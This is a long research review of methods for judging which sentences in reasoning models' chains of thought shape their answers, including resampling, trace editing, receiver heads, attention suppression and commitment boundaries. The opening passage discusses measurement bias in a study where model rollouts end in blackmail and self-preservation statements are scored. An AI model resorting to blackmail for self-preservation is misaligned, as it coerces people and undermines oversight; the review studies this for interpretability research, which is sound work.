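Suppose the text before a planning sentence already determines that 80% of rollouts will end in blackmail, and the sentence only states the decision. The model mentions the plan again later in 90% of the rollouts that end in blackmail and in 10% of the others. Keeping only the rollouts that never mention it leaves 8% of all rollouts that end in blackmail and 18% that don't, so the blackmail rate among those kept is 8/26, or 31%. The sentence had no effect on the outcome, but the apparent fall from 80% to 31% gives it an importance of 0.57 nats.

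Redrawing avoids this bias if the experimenter cuts the trace before each sentence where the content returns and redraws that sentence until the content is absent. In the example, the model would still be committed to blackmail in 80% of cases, so the rate would stay at 80%. This procedure estimates what the model would do if it could never write the content.

The resilience procedure comes close to this, but two details can bring the bias back. It cuts at the closest match rather than the first, which can leave an earlier restatement in place. The importance measure also excludes rollouts that still contain the content after the maximum number of rounds, and the size of the bias depends on how many are excluded.

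The bias is a bigger problem for the finding about plans than for the one about self-preservation. A model usually states a plan to blackmail someone before doing it, so leaving out rollouts with a plan also leaves out many that end in blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance was fairly uniform across sentence categories, and planning stood out only under the stricter measure. If self-preservation statements also tend to accompany blackmail, the same bias would exaggerate their importance, yet they still scored close to zero.

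### Corrupting the traces of reasoning models

Two studies from 2026 edited traces on a much larger scale and got quite different results. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each trace after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and applied seven edits at each point:

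- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters in the last step
- a paragraph from Wikipedia in place of the last step
- an incorrect next step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning

The original model then continued each edited trace eight times. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five continuations were correct.

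The models were almost perfectly robust to the edits in most cases. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. After a paragraph about slavery and the Constitution, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to it. Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 53% to 665% on average, depending on the model.

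The paraphrase caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in untouched traces but only 7.6% after a paraphrase. After the other edits, doubt rose for about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing removes expressions of doubt that help the model recover. That is plausible, but the paraphrase also replaced much more text than the other edits, which changed or added only one step.

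The high recovery rates were measured only on problems that all nine models had solved, so the models could often have reached the answer again from the question. Some of the supposed errors may also have been harmless. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the original. The paper's example of an incorrect step is that the new number equals both 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are true, so a model that continues to the right answer, 64, had no error to correct.

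### Early, middle and late edits

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that errors spread much more often. They mainly studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, which writes out steps when asked but is not a reasoning model. For 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly, they changed one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through its answer, removed everything after that step and had the model continue. Across 21,238 continuations, the final answer was wrong after 33.5% of early edits, 27.4% of middle edits and 22.5% of late ones.

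It would be easy to take these figures as evidence that early steps have more influence, but Jia and Mu warn that the number of remaining steps and the difficulty of the task also contribute. Errors spread in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left and in 41.0% with nine or more. Comparing only edits with three or four steps left changes the order:

| Edits included | Early (% wrong) | Middle (% wrong) | Late (% wrong) |
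|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 33.5 | 27.4 | 22.5 |
| Three or four steps left | 29.4 | 23.1 | 30.6 |

In the second row, late edits come from short chains, which were more common on difficult tasks. Error rates were 3.9% on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU (a general-knowledge test), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The figures for hard tasks may be too high. People who checked a random sample found an error rate of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the automatic labels.

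A wrong answer after an edit may not be due to the edit's content. The model always chose its most likely next token, so continuing from the same point without an edit would have reproduced the original correct answer. Any change of wording, even a harmless one, could change the rest of the trace. The model normally gets 25.2% of MMLU questions and 42.1% of BIG-Bench Hard questions wrong, close to the error rates after an edit. It should do better than that on questions it has already solved, but only a comparison with a harmless edit at the same point would show how much the false content lowers accuracy.

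The content of an edit matters to some extent. On MMLU, contradicting a premise led to a wrong answer 8.5% of the time, while confidently asserting a wrong answer did so 31.0% of the time. Jia and Mu also found that errors spread far less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with error rates of 2.7% to 16.8% on the three sets. For that model, they edited the numbered steps written after the reasoning trace, so if the intact trace was still in the context, the model could have read the right answer there.

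### Answers left in the text

Many solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If an experimenter corrupts the last third of a solution, that line changes too, and the model may copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* tests this by removing the answer line and leaving the reasoning intact. On GSM8K problems, corrupting the last third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 points with the answer line present and by 4 points without it. The effect came mainly from the stated answer, so an experimenter who kept the line would wrongly conclude that the last steps matter most.

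The paper also combines correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect answer lines. These are the accuracies for the same model on 300 problems:

| Reasoning | Correct answer line (%) | Wrong answer line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong | 95 | 2 |

Wrong reasoning barely lowers accuracy when the answer line is correct, but correct reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40% when the answer line is wrong.

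How often a model follows a stated wrong answer depends on the model and on where the answer appears. Given correct reasoning and a wrong final line, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed the wrong line 98% of the time, while the much larger Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution and 2% of the time when it came before the question. These models mostly read finished solutions they had not written, so the percentages may not apply to a model in the middle of its own trace. The altered first steps that Liao and colleagues used had a similar flaw, since they ended with a stated result.

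### Checks for an edit experiment

An experimenter can guard against most of these errors with a few additions to the design:

1. Sample the replacement sentences from the model at the point of the edit. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should check that each expresses the intended meaning and adds no new plan or fact. Other sampled sentences from the same point, with a different meaning, make a good comparison.
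2. Use the same questions and positions for every kind of edit. If the model never produces a suitable on-policy sentence at some position, leave that position out for off-policy edits too. When comparing early and late edits, also match the number of remaining steps.
3. Search the edited text for the final answer, right or wrong, and remove it. Measure accuracy from the question alone and after a harmless edit of similar length.
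4. Record how often the removed content returns and how often the model corrects the edit. Report the results for all rollouts first. To keep the content out completely, cut at its first return and redraw, and report how many rollouts still contain it at the end.

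## What attention patterns show about influential sentences

Resampling and editing change the text and measure what follows, whereas attention analysis uses the finished trace as it is. One pass of the model over the trace produces all of its attention weights, so a researcher can see which earlier sentences each later sentence attended to without generating any rollouts, although a large weight doesn't guarantee that the earlier sentence had a large effect.

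### Finding receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues suspected that important sentences draw attention from much of the later trace, and that a few specialized heads supply most of it. They call these receiver heads, and they find them in four steps:

1. For each head, average the weights between all the tokens of one sentence and all the tokens of another. This gives a table with one number for each pair of sentences.
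2. Score each sentence by averaging the attention it receives from later sentences, counting only those at least four sentences away. Neighbouring sentences attend to each other heavily and would otherwise swamp the long-range links.
3. Calculate the kurtosis of each head's scores in every trace, and average it over the traces. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for most of the spread.
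4. Take the heads with the highest kurtosis, usually the top 16. A sentence's receiver-head score is its average score across those heads.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Suppose two heads each score ten sentences, with an average of 0.02. The first head gives 0.01 to five sentences and 0.03 to the other five, so its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. The second gives 0.01 to nine sentences and 0.11 to the tenth, so its kurtosis is 8.1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

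The measure depends only on the shape of the scores, so if the second head's scores were all ten times smaller, its kurtosis would still be 8.1. A head can therefore qualify while putting nearly all its weight somewhere else. Kurtosis also grows with the length of the trace. A single spike among 100 otherwise equal sentences gives 98, and two equal spikes give 48. As a result, long traces count for more in the average, and heads that single out one sentence rank above heads that single out several.

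### How well the scores hold up

Some heads behave this way consistently. When Bogdan and colleagues split their problems into two halves, a head's kurtosis in one half correlated with its kurtosis in the other at 0.67. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But pairs of randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Any feature of a sentence that attracts attention from heads in general, such as its position, would produce this kind of agreement.

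Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, partly allow for this by subtracting the average profile of all the heads before calculating kurtosis, though their sentence scores still include that profile. They use receiver heads to choose which sentences to delete from a trace, so that a competitor's model trained on the trace learns less. The reasoning model that wrote the traces and Llama-3.2-3B each scored the same 128 traces through their own receiver heads. Before Llama trained on such traces, the two models' rankings of sentences correlated at 0.70 on mathematics problems and 0.67 on general-knowledge questions. After training, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.71.

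Hartman and colleagues take the rise as evidence that a student model inherits its teacher's thought anchors. The starting figures matter more here because they suggest that much of the score reflects a sentence's wording or position, and an ordinary language model responds to those in nearly the same way.

Bogdan and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving the traces of their 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model to its base model, which had no reasoning training. The reasoning model paid 1.8 times as much attention to the highest-ranked sentences as the base model did. The same test on R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no difference, and the researchers call their conclusion about reasoning models "somewhat tenuous". Even the Qwen result has another possible explanation, since the base model was reading text it would have been unlikely to write.

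Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks received the most attention through receiver heads, and calculations received little. In the resampling results, plans and doubts also had high counterfactual importance, but self-checks did not. A check may attract attention because it restates earlier results in one place, even when it leaves the answer unchanged. The ranking of sentence types was similar in the Llama model, but there Bogdan and colleagues used the top 64 heads because this made the differences more pronounced. Choosing the number of heads that way tends to exaggerate the result.

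A sentence's receiver-head score is only weakly correlated with its effect on distant later sentences, as measured by resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.22, and it was positive in 18 of 20 traces. If both scores followed a normal distribution, about 18% of the sentences in the top tenth for attention would also be in the top tenth for effect, compared with 10% by chance. Noise in the resampling estimates lowers the correlation, but it would probably still be weak without that noise. If half the variation in those estimates were noise, the corrected correlation would be about 0.31.

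The legal-reasoning project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found nearly the same correlation, 0.23, using a cruder method. They asked models to reach verdicts in invented criminal cases and compared each sentence's average attention with the effect of resampling it. Recent sentences drew the most attention regardless of their importance, and most thought anchors received less than the average. The sentence that gave the verdict didn't consistently attend to the anchors either. Noise could be hiding a stronger relationship, since the project lasted only five days and the small model it used for internal analysis had only five cases with ten rollouts.

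The project also found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31 of 32. JeaniceK and colleagues consider this consistent with the original work. But Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads were concentrated in later layers only in their Qwen model, and saw no such trend in the same Llama model on mathematics. Where the heads appear may depend on the subject or on details of the method.

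### Removing receiver heads

If receiver heads are important for reasoning, disabling them should do more damage than disabling other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. For every receiver head they disabled, the control condition disabled another head in the same layer. Matching by layer matters because receiver heads in the Qwen model cluster in late layers, and layers differ in importance.

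| Accuracy in % (95% interval) | No heads disabled | 256 of 1,920 disabled | 512 of 1,920 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads | 64.1 (56.0–72.1) | 48.8 (39.3–58.3) | 27.7 (17.2–38.2) |
| Control heads | 64.1 (56.0–72.1) | 52.7 (43.0–62.5) | 37.3 (27.5–47.1) |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Disabling 512 produced a significant gap of 9.6 points between the two conditions (p = 0.02). The intervals overlap, but both conditions used the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem gives a more sensitive test. Excluding responses that ran past the token limit left the gap almost unchanged.

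The 512 heads with the highest kurtosis matter somewhat more, as a group, than other heads in their layers. The experiment doesn't show that the 16 heads used to score sentences matter, because disabling eight times as many had no clear effect. Most of the damage from disabling 512 heads isn't specific to receiver heads, since disabling control heads alone lowered accuracy by 26.8 points. In some late layers, more than half the heads counted as receivers, so the controls were the heads with the lowest kurtosis and included some receivers. That overlap would tend to shrink the gap between the receiver and control results.

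The gap also doesn't show that these heads help by attending to thought anchors, because disabling a head removes everything it does, including its attention to the question and to neighbouring words. A more direct test would leave the heads running and block only their attention to the highest-scoring sentences. As a control, it would separately block their attention to sentences of another kind that they attend to equally.

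A small group of heads can have a large effect when researchers select heads that do a specific job. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about images, and selects heads that attend to the part of the image containing the evidence. Disabling eight of them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed nothing. The model had to answer immediately in that test, whereas a long trace gives a damaged model many chances to correct itself. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this as a reason they had to disable so many heads.

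Selecting heads by their attention can also miss some that matter. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) looks for heads through which a persuasive passage changes a model's answer. The heads it selected measurably affected the answer, but they put only 39.7% of their attention on the passage while processing the answer text. The rest went to the answer options, the instructions, formatting tokens and other places.

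### Blocking attention to one sentence

In a second method, attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and run the model over the rest of the trace as written. At each later token, they calculate the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the block. They then average the logarithms of these divergences over the tokens of each later sentence. Running one pass per sentence produces a table of the effect of every sentence on every later one.

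The method keeps the text after the blocked sentence fixed, so it doesn't measure effects on later sentences that come from changes to the text in between. In the sum 47 + 38, blocking attention to "carry 1" makes the 1 in "4 + 3 + 1 = 8" harder to predict but barely affects the 8. Resampling would count changes to both, since without the carry the model would write "4 + 3 = 7".

This makes suppression useful for tracing links between particular sentences. In the hexadecimal example, it linked the early doubt about the answer of 20 bits to the later discovery that two answers conflicted and to the eventual explanation about leading zeros.

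The main objection to blocking attention is that it puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Later text may refer to a result whose source the model can no longer attend to, and its predictions may change because of that gap rather than the missing content. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and use resampling as a check, since resampling always gives the model ordinary text. The tables from the two methods correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total, the average was 0.34.

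That is modest support, and distance could explain some of the correlation. If both measures are higher for neighbouring sentences, they will correlate even if they rank those neighbours differently. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would remove this effect.

Repeated wording also produces high scores. JeaniceK and colleagues used a version of the method that deletes the sentence from the text. In one case about drug possession, the third sentence strongly affected the nineteenth. Both contained the phrases "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", so the later wording may simply have been easier to predict after the model had seen it once. Deleting facts from the case description mainly affected sentences that repeated those facts. A sentence can therefore score highly because the model later copies it, even if the repetition plays no part in the verdict.

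### AttriCoT's alternative

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from June 2026, criticizes the use of KL divergence here because it measures the change in the whole distribution over possible tokens, including tokens the model didn't write. Suppose a sentence begins with "So", which had a probability of 0.5, and removing an earlier step moves most of the other 0.5 from "Then" to "Next". The divergence is large, but "So" is exactly as likely as before.

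The paper's own method, AttriCoT, removes each step in turn and measures how far the log probability of the later text falls. If removing a step lowers the probability of a later token from 0.9 to 0.3, the log probability falls by 1.1. The method then fits a linear model in which each earlier step adds a fixed amount to the log probability of a later one. By default, AttriCoT removes one step at a time, and the fit reduces to subtraction. The fit adds information only when some runs remove two or more steps together.

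To compare methods, the researchers removed up to 20% of the steps before a given piece of text, choosing those each method ranked highest, and measured how much less likely the text became. AttriCoT did best in nearly every combination of model and dataset. On GSM8K, it scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of the KL method, but on logic puzzles the two were almost equal. The test favours AttriCoT because both the method and the test measure the fall in log probability after a removal. The results show that AttriCoT predicts the effect of removing several steps from the effect of removing one, but not that it finds the steps that led the model to its answer.

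The comparison revealed a weakness in the original measure. As published, the measure takes the logarithm of each token's divergence before averaging, but the released code skips this step. The version without the logarithm did better for all four models. Taking the logarithm gives a lot of weight to tokens that hardly change. If one token in a sentence changes by 1 nat and nine others by 0.001, the plain average is about 0.1. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.002, which ranks the sentence below one in which all ten tokens change by 0.01.

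The same researchers tried a version that uses attention weights and needs less computation. It sets the weights on a step to zero in a single layer and estimates the effect on the output without running most of the remaining layers. On GSM8K, it scored only 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT. Weights from one layer were clearly a poor substitute for removing the text, but the shortcut is too crude to be a fair test of attention in general.

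### Where a sentence stands in the trace

A sentence's position affects its receiver-head score even if its content is irrelevant. Bogdan and colleagues describe two opposing effects of position.

Early sentences can get higher attention scores because of their position. The attention weights from any token sum to one, so each sentence's share tends to shrink as the trace grows. If each sentence in a 144-sentence trace divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier sentences, sentence 10 gets an average score of about 0.018 and sentence 120 gets about 0.0075. Position alone makes the earlier sentence's score 2.4 times as high.

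Late sentences, however, are closer to the text that follows them, and attention is stronger over short distances. Suppose each sentence receives attention of 0.04 from each of the ten nearest sentences that count towards its score, and 0.01 from each of the others. Sentence 10, with 131 such sentences after it, averages 0.012, while sentence 120, with 21, averages 0.024.

There is no reason for the two effects to cancel. In exploratory checks, Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position invalidated their results, and they corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences. But the kinds of sentence they compare tend to occur at different points in a trace, so position could still explain some of the differences between them.

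AttriCoT's scores showed the second problem. Average influence appeared to rise steeply towards the end of many traces, which the researchers attribute to the averaging, because the last steps have only nearby text after them. When they gave more weight to nearby text at every position, the rise disappeared and the middle of the curve became roughly flat. Influence was highest at the very start and then fell on all five datasets for one model, but only on some datasets for the other three. The corrected measure mainly covers text soon after each step, so it is evidence that first steps shape what comes next, but it provides little evidence about their effect on the final answer.

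A simple way to correct receiver-head scores is to calculate each sentence's score from the same number of later sentences, then compare it with the average at that position in other traces. This would exclude sentences near the end, which have too few sentences after them.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of the context, whatever that token is. This pattern is called an attention sink, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) credits its discovery to Xiao and colleagues in 2023. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), they were trying to save memory by letting a model attend only to recent text. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as it could no longer attend to the first few tokens, and keeping four of them restored its performance.

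The attention sink depends more on position than on the particular token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with and without a special marker at the start of every text. Models trained with the marker lose the sink if the marker is missing, while models trained without it form a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. According to the paper, the sink limits how much a head mixes information between tokens by giving the head somewhere to put its weight when it has nothing useful to gather.

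Sinks are a clear example of tokens that receive heavy attention but pass on little information. A head multiplies its attention weight on each token by a vector called the token's value, and passes on the result. The 2024 study found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head can put most of its weight there and pass on almost nothing. Researchers still disagree about whether the sink is completely inert. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries structured information about the whole input.

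The first token of the context normally belongs to the prompt or is a marker before it, so an attention sink there isn't evidence that the opening of the reasoning trace matters. But a researcher who counts the prompt as part of the opening will find that the opening dominates in almost any model. Sinks can also distort comparisons within a trace. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the first token has only 5% left for everything else, but kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, so the head can still rank as a receiver head.

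Other tokens with little content can attract attention too. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation did so in a translation model, and it recommends filtering out such tokens before analyzing the weights. Reasoning models have a different design, but the same precaution is easy to apply. Researchers can drop the first token and the punctuation, rescale the remaining weights, and check whether the same sentences still rank highest.

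### Restated questions at the start of a trace

Reasoning models often begin by restating the question. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found this in 71% to 86% of GSM8K traces from three open models. The paper proposes that the restatement refocuses the model's attention on the problem, based mainly on evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 1,319 questions.

In the middle layers, tokens in correct traces put an average of 14.5% of their attention on the opening, compared with 11.6% in wrong traces. Attention to the original question differed much less, averaging 12.2% in correct traces and 11.5% in wrong ones. The gap in attention to the opening remained when Hao and colleagues defined the opening as the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of every trace.

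But the gap has little to do with restating the question, because it is just as large in traces that don't. These are their figures for average attention to the opening in the last layer:

| Traces | Correct answer (%) | Wrong answer (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a restated question | 13.7 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Without one | 13.3 | 9.9 | 3.4 |

Restating the question is associated with only about half a point more attention to the opening, so something else must explain the gap between correct and wrong traces.

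Trace length is one possible explanation for the gap between correct and wrong traces. The average covers every token in the trace, including the opening's own tokens, which attend strongly to each other because they are close together. If the 64 tokens of an opening put 40% of their attention on the opening and all later tokens put 10% there, the average is 16.4% for a 300-token trace and 13.8% for a 500-token trace. The reported figures for 64-token openings are 16.8% for correct traces and 13.9% for wrong ones. Wrong traces are often longer, as Zhu and colleagues found on competition problems, so length alone could produce a gap of this size. Comparing correct and wrong traces of the same length would show whether it does.

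Hao and colleagues also cut failed traces in half and let the model continue, either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again". The insertion raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% for the Llama model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B, but made no difference for a base model without reasoning training. Both versions used the same random seeds, so the inserted words did help. They came halfway through the trace, though, so the experiment doesn't test whether restating the question at the start has the same effect. It also didn't test a different interruption, such as a prompt to check the arithmetic, which might help just as much without sending the model back to the question.

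## Finding when the answer is settled

To find when the answer stopped changing, an experimenter can cut a finished trace after every sentence, make the model answer at each cut, and look for the cut after which the answer stays the same. Attention weights don't provide this information, though they do show which sentences the later text draws on.

### Cutting a trace after every sentence

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this method on a 175-billion-parameter chat model before today's reasoning models existed:

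1. Sample the model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question and split it into sentences.
2. Keep none of the sentences, then the first, then the first two, and so on. Each time, ask for the single most likely answer.
3. Record how often each answer matches the one given after the full reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. In their tests, the reasoning averaged only four sentences. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

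A low rate of change may only mean that the questions are easy. On the easiest task, grade-school science questions, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. The two answers can differ only where at least one is wrong, so they could differ on at most 8% of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) makes a similar objection in its title and divides the agreement rate by a normalizing term for each model and dataset.

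Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest rate of change after AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point.

*LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure, which is how much the log probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are removed. Cutting the trace short also avoids unnatural edits.

### Two curves for one trace

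Forced answers and rollouts can date the same answer very differently. Suppose a small model can't add 47 and 38 in one go, but nearly always carries out the written method correctly. These figures are invented:

| Text so far | Share of rollouts ending in 85 | Share of forced answers that are 85 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| "7 + 8 = 15." | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| "Write 5, carry 1." | 0.99 | 0.20 |
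| "4 + 3 + 1 = 8." | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The answer was settled before the model wrote anything, judged by the rollouts, but only at the last addition, judged by the forced answers. Dalton's interrupted sums showed the same kind of gap in real traces.

The forced answer can also settle before the value does. A model might answer 85 if stopped, but if allowed to continue, it might begin a needless check and end with 75 in three rollouts out of ten. The forced answer is then stable, while the value is only 0.7.

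Value and forced-answer accuracy also behave differently when averaged over many traces. For any one question, the average value stays level from start to finish because advantages average to zero, so it cannot show whether the model needs the written steps. The accuracy of forced answers can change, and its rise from 10% to 95% in the table shows that the model does need them.

### The commitment boundary

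Scalena and colleagues truncated the reasoning traces of three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B, and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. After every sentence, they closed the thinking block, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

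The rise was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the questions. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Gemma, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

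The outcome can be nearly certain before a sharp boundary appears. In the table above, the forced answer also jumps at one sentence, although the model was almost certain to reach 85 from the start. On mathematics problems, the boundary may often be the sentence where the result first appears or becomes easy to work out. Rollouts from earlier sentences would show whether the model was already likely to reach the same answer, but the study relied on forced answers.

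Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, changing each selected number by 1 to 5. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in that text. In the other they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, text before the boundary corrupted (%) | Answer kept, text after the boundary corrupted (%) |
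|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The comparison favours the early text because the two conditions differ in more than the position of the damage. The model still had an intact first part when the later text was corrupt, and that part was enough to produce the answer by itself, but it had no intact text at all when the first part was corrupt. A fairer test would keep the whole trace in both conditions, and the model might then recover the answer from an intact ending.

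The intact first part was sufficient in every trace tested, yet corrupting half the later numbers still changed the answer 28% of the time. This counts against the view that the later text has no effect on the answer. The model evidently uses that text, even if it normally agrees with what came before.

### The traces they left out

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They also required the full trace to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. These rules make sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but they remove the cases in which the model can answer from the question alone. The comparison of jumps covers 3,119 of the roughly 8,000 traces that gpt-oss-20b generated for MATH-500. If the model could have answered most of the others without reasoning, the typical boundary over all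 traces would be at the question.

The second rule also removes nearly all traces that end in a wrong answer, so the results provide little evidence about when wrong answers become fixed, which is the most important question for bad openings.

The researchers measured confidence from an answer's first token, so they also discarded traces in which two different answers, such as 49 and 420, began with the same token. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME.

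The boundary is also hard to use while a model is still writing. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect it and stopped the model when a probe fired. On MATH-500, their most cautious setting kept 98% of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. The probes sometimes fired too soon, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that text after the true boundary mattered.

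### When a forced end of thinking does not end it

Truncation works only if the model stops reasoning when the experimenter closes its thinking block. The closing marker is just another token, and the model can keep reasoning in the visible answer. If the answer depends on this extra reasoning, it will seem to have been settled earlier in the original trace than it was.

A model may still be able to calculate after a cue for an immediate answer. In one example from Scalena and colleagues, Gemma wrote its final answer as "21+56-7=70". They allowed up to 64 tokens for each forced answer, enough for a sum like that. If Gemma often calculates inside its answers, this could partly explain why its boundary comes so early. For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can avoid the problem by reading the probabilities of the answer letters directly. For other questions, the experimenter needs to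 check the continuations for new working and should count any that contain it as failed truncations.

A token limit can cause the opposite error by stopping the model before it answers. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without thinking, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of responses, depending on the instructions. Thinking with a limit of 1,024 tokens seemed to help, lowering the range to 45% to 95%. But 31 of the 35 thinking responses without a recommendation had run out of tokens. With a limit of 4,096, the range was again 85% to 100%.

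### First solutions and later ones

Reasoning models often solve a problem, then try again another way. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *FoE*, short for "Forest of Errors", that the first solution in a trace is usually better than the later ones. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond and sorted the traces by whether the first and later solutions were right, leaving out traces where both were right.

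In 13.0% to 21.2% of the remaining cases, later solutions spoiled a correct first one, and in 0.9% to 7.1% they fixed a wrong one. The paper also reports that 75.4% to 82.8% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong, but those figures are percentages of all the cases in the table. Among wrong first solutions alone, the share was 92% to 99%.

Calculating the share of right first solutions that were later spoiled requires the omitted cases. For example, if both solutions are right in 60% of all traces, and a right first solution is spoiled in 18% of the rest, then this spoiling occurs in about 7% of all traces and affects roughly one in nine right first solutions.

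Differing definitions explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the claim that text after the commitment boundary has little effect. Scalena and colleagues define commitment by the trace's final answer, so if a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, they count the right answer as an intermediate guess. Their filters would also remove most such traces for ending with a wrong answer. The answer is therefore stable after the boundary partly because they choose the boundary after seeing the final answer.

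Wrong first solutions may persist because early mistakes trap the model, or because the questions are too hard for it. The same ambiguity applies to the failed traces that Zhu and colleagues studied. Only a comparison with fresh attempts could distinguish the two explanations.

The "forest" in the title is a set of trees that map the errors in a trace. Jiang and colleagues used language models to find each error and link it to the earlier error that most likely led to it. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, first solutions contained an average of 6.9 trees and later ones 8.1. When the researchers inserted a warning about an early error, the model actually corrected it 67.1% of the time during the first solution, but mostly made cosmetic changes or refused during later ones. This is better evidence that errors become harder to remove, though the links between errors still depend on how a language model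 interprets the text.

### The shape of value curves

Du and colleagues also sorted responses by how the value changed from step to step. They called a value high if at least 32 of the 50 rollouts reached the chosen answer, enough to be confident that the true value was above 0.5.

The value of the correct answer was high from the first step onwards in 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking on and 24% with it off. Du and colleagues use the bare question as the first point on the curve, so these responses were already likely to end correctly before the model wrote anything. On a wider set of problems with thinking off, the share also rose with model size, from 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

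The 61% figure is probably too high for thinking responses in general. Because of the cost, Du and colleagues dropped responses longer than 600 steps, which left 81% of them. Long responses tend to come from hard questions, so the dropped ones were probably less likely to have a high value throughout. If none of them did, the share would fall to about half.

For responses that ended wrongly, they tracked the value of the particular wrong answer:

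| Curve of the wrong answer's value | Thinking on (%) | Thinking off, three model sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 12.4 | 1–3 |
| Gradual climb | 59 | 39–46 |
| Sudden climb | 24 | 48–56 |

A climb counts as sudden if a single step accounts for at least half of it. So most wrong answers were not determined by the question, and with thinking on, most didn't depend on a single bad step either.

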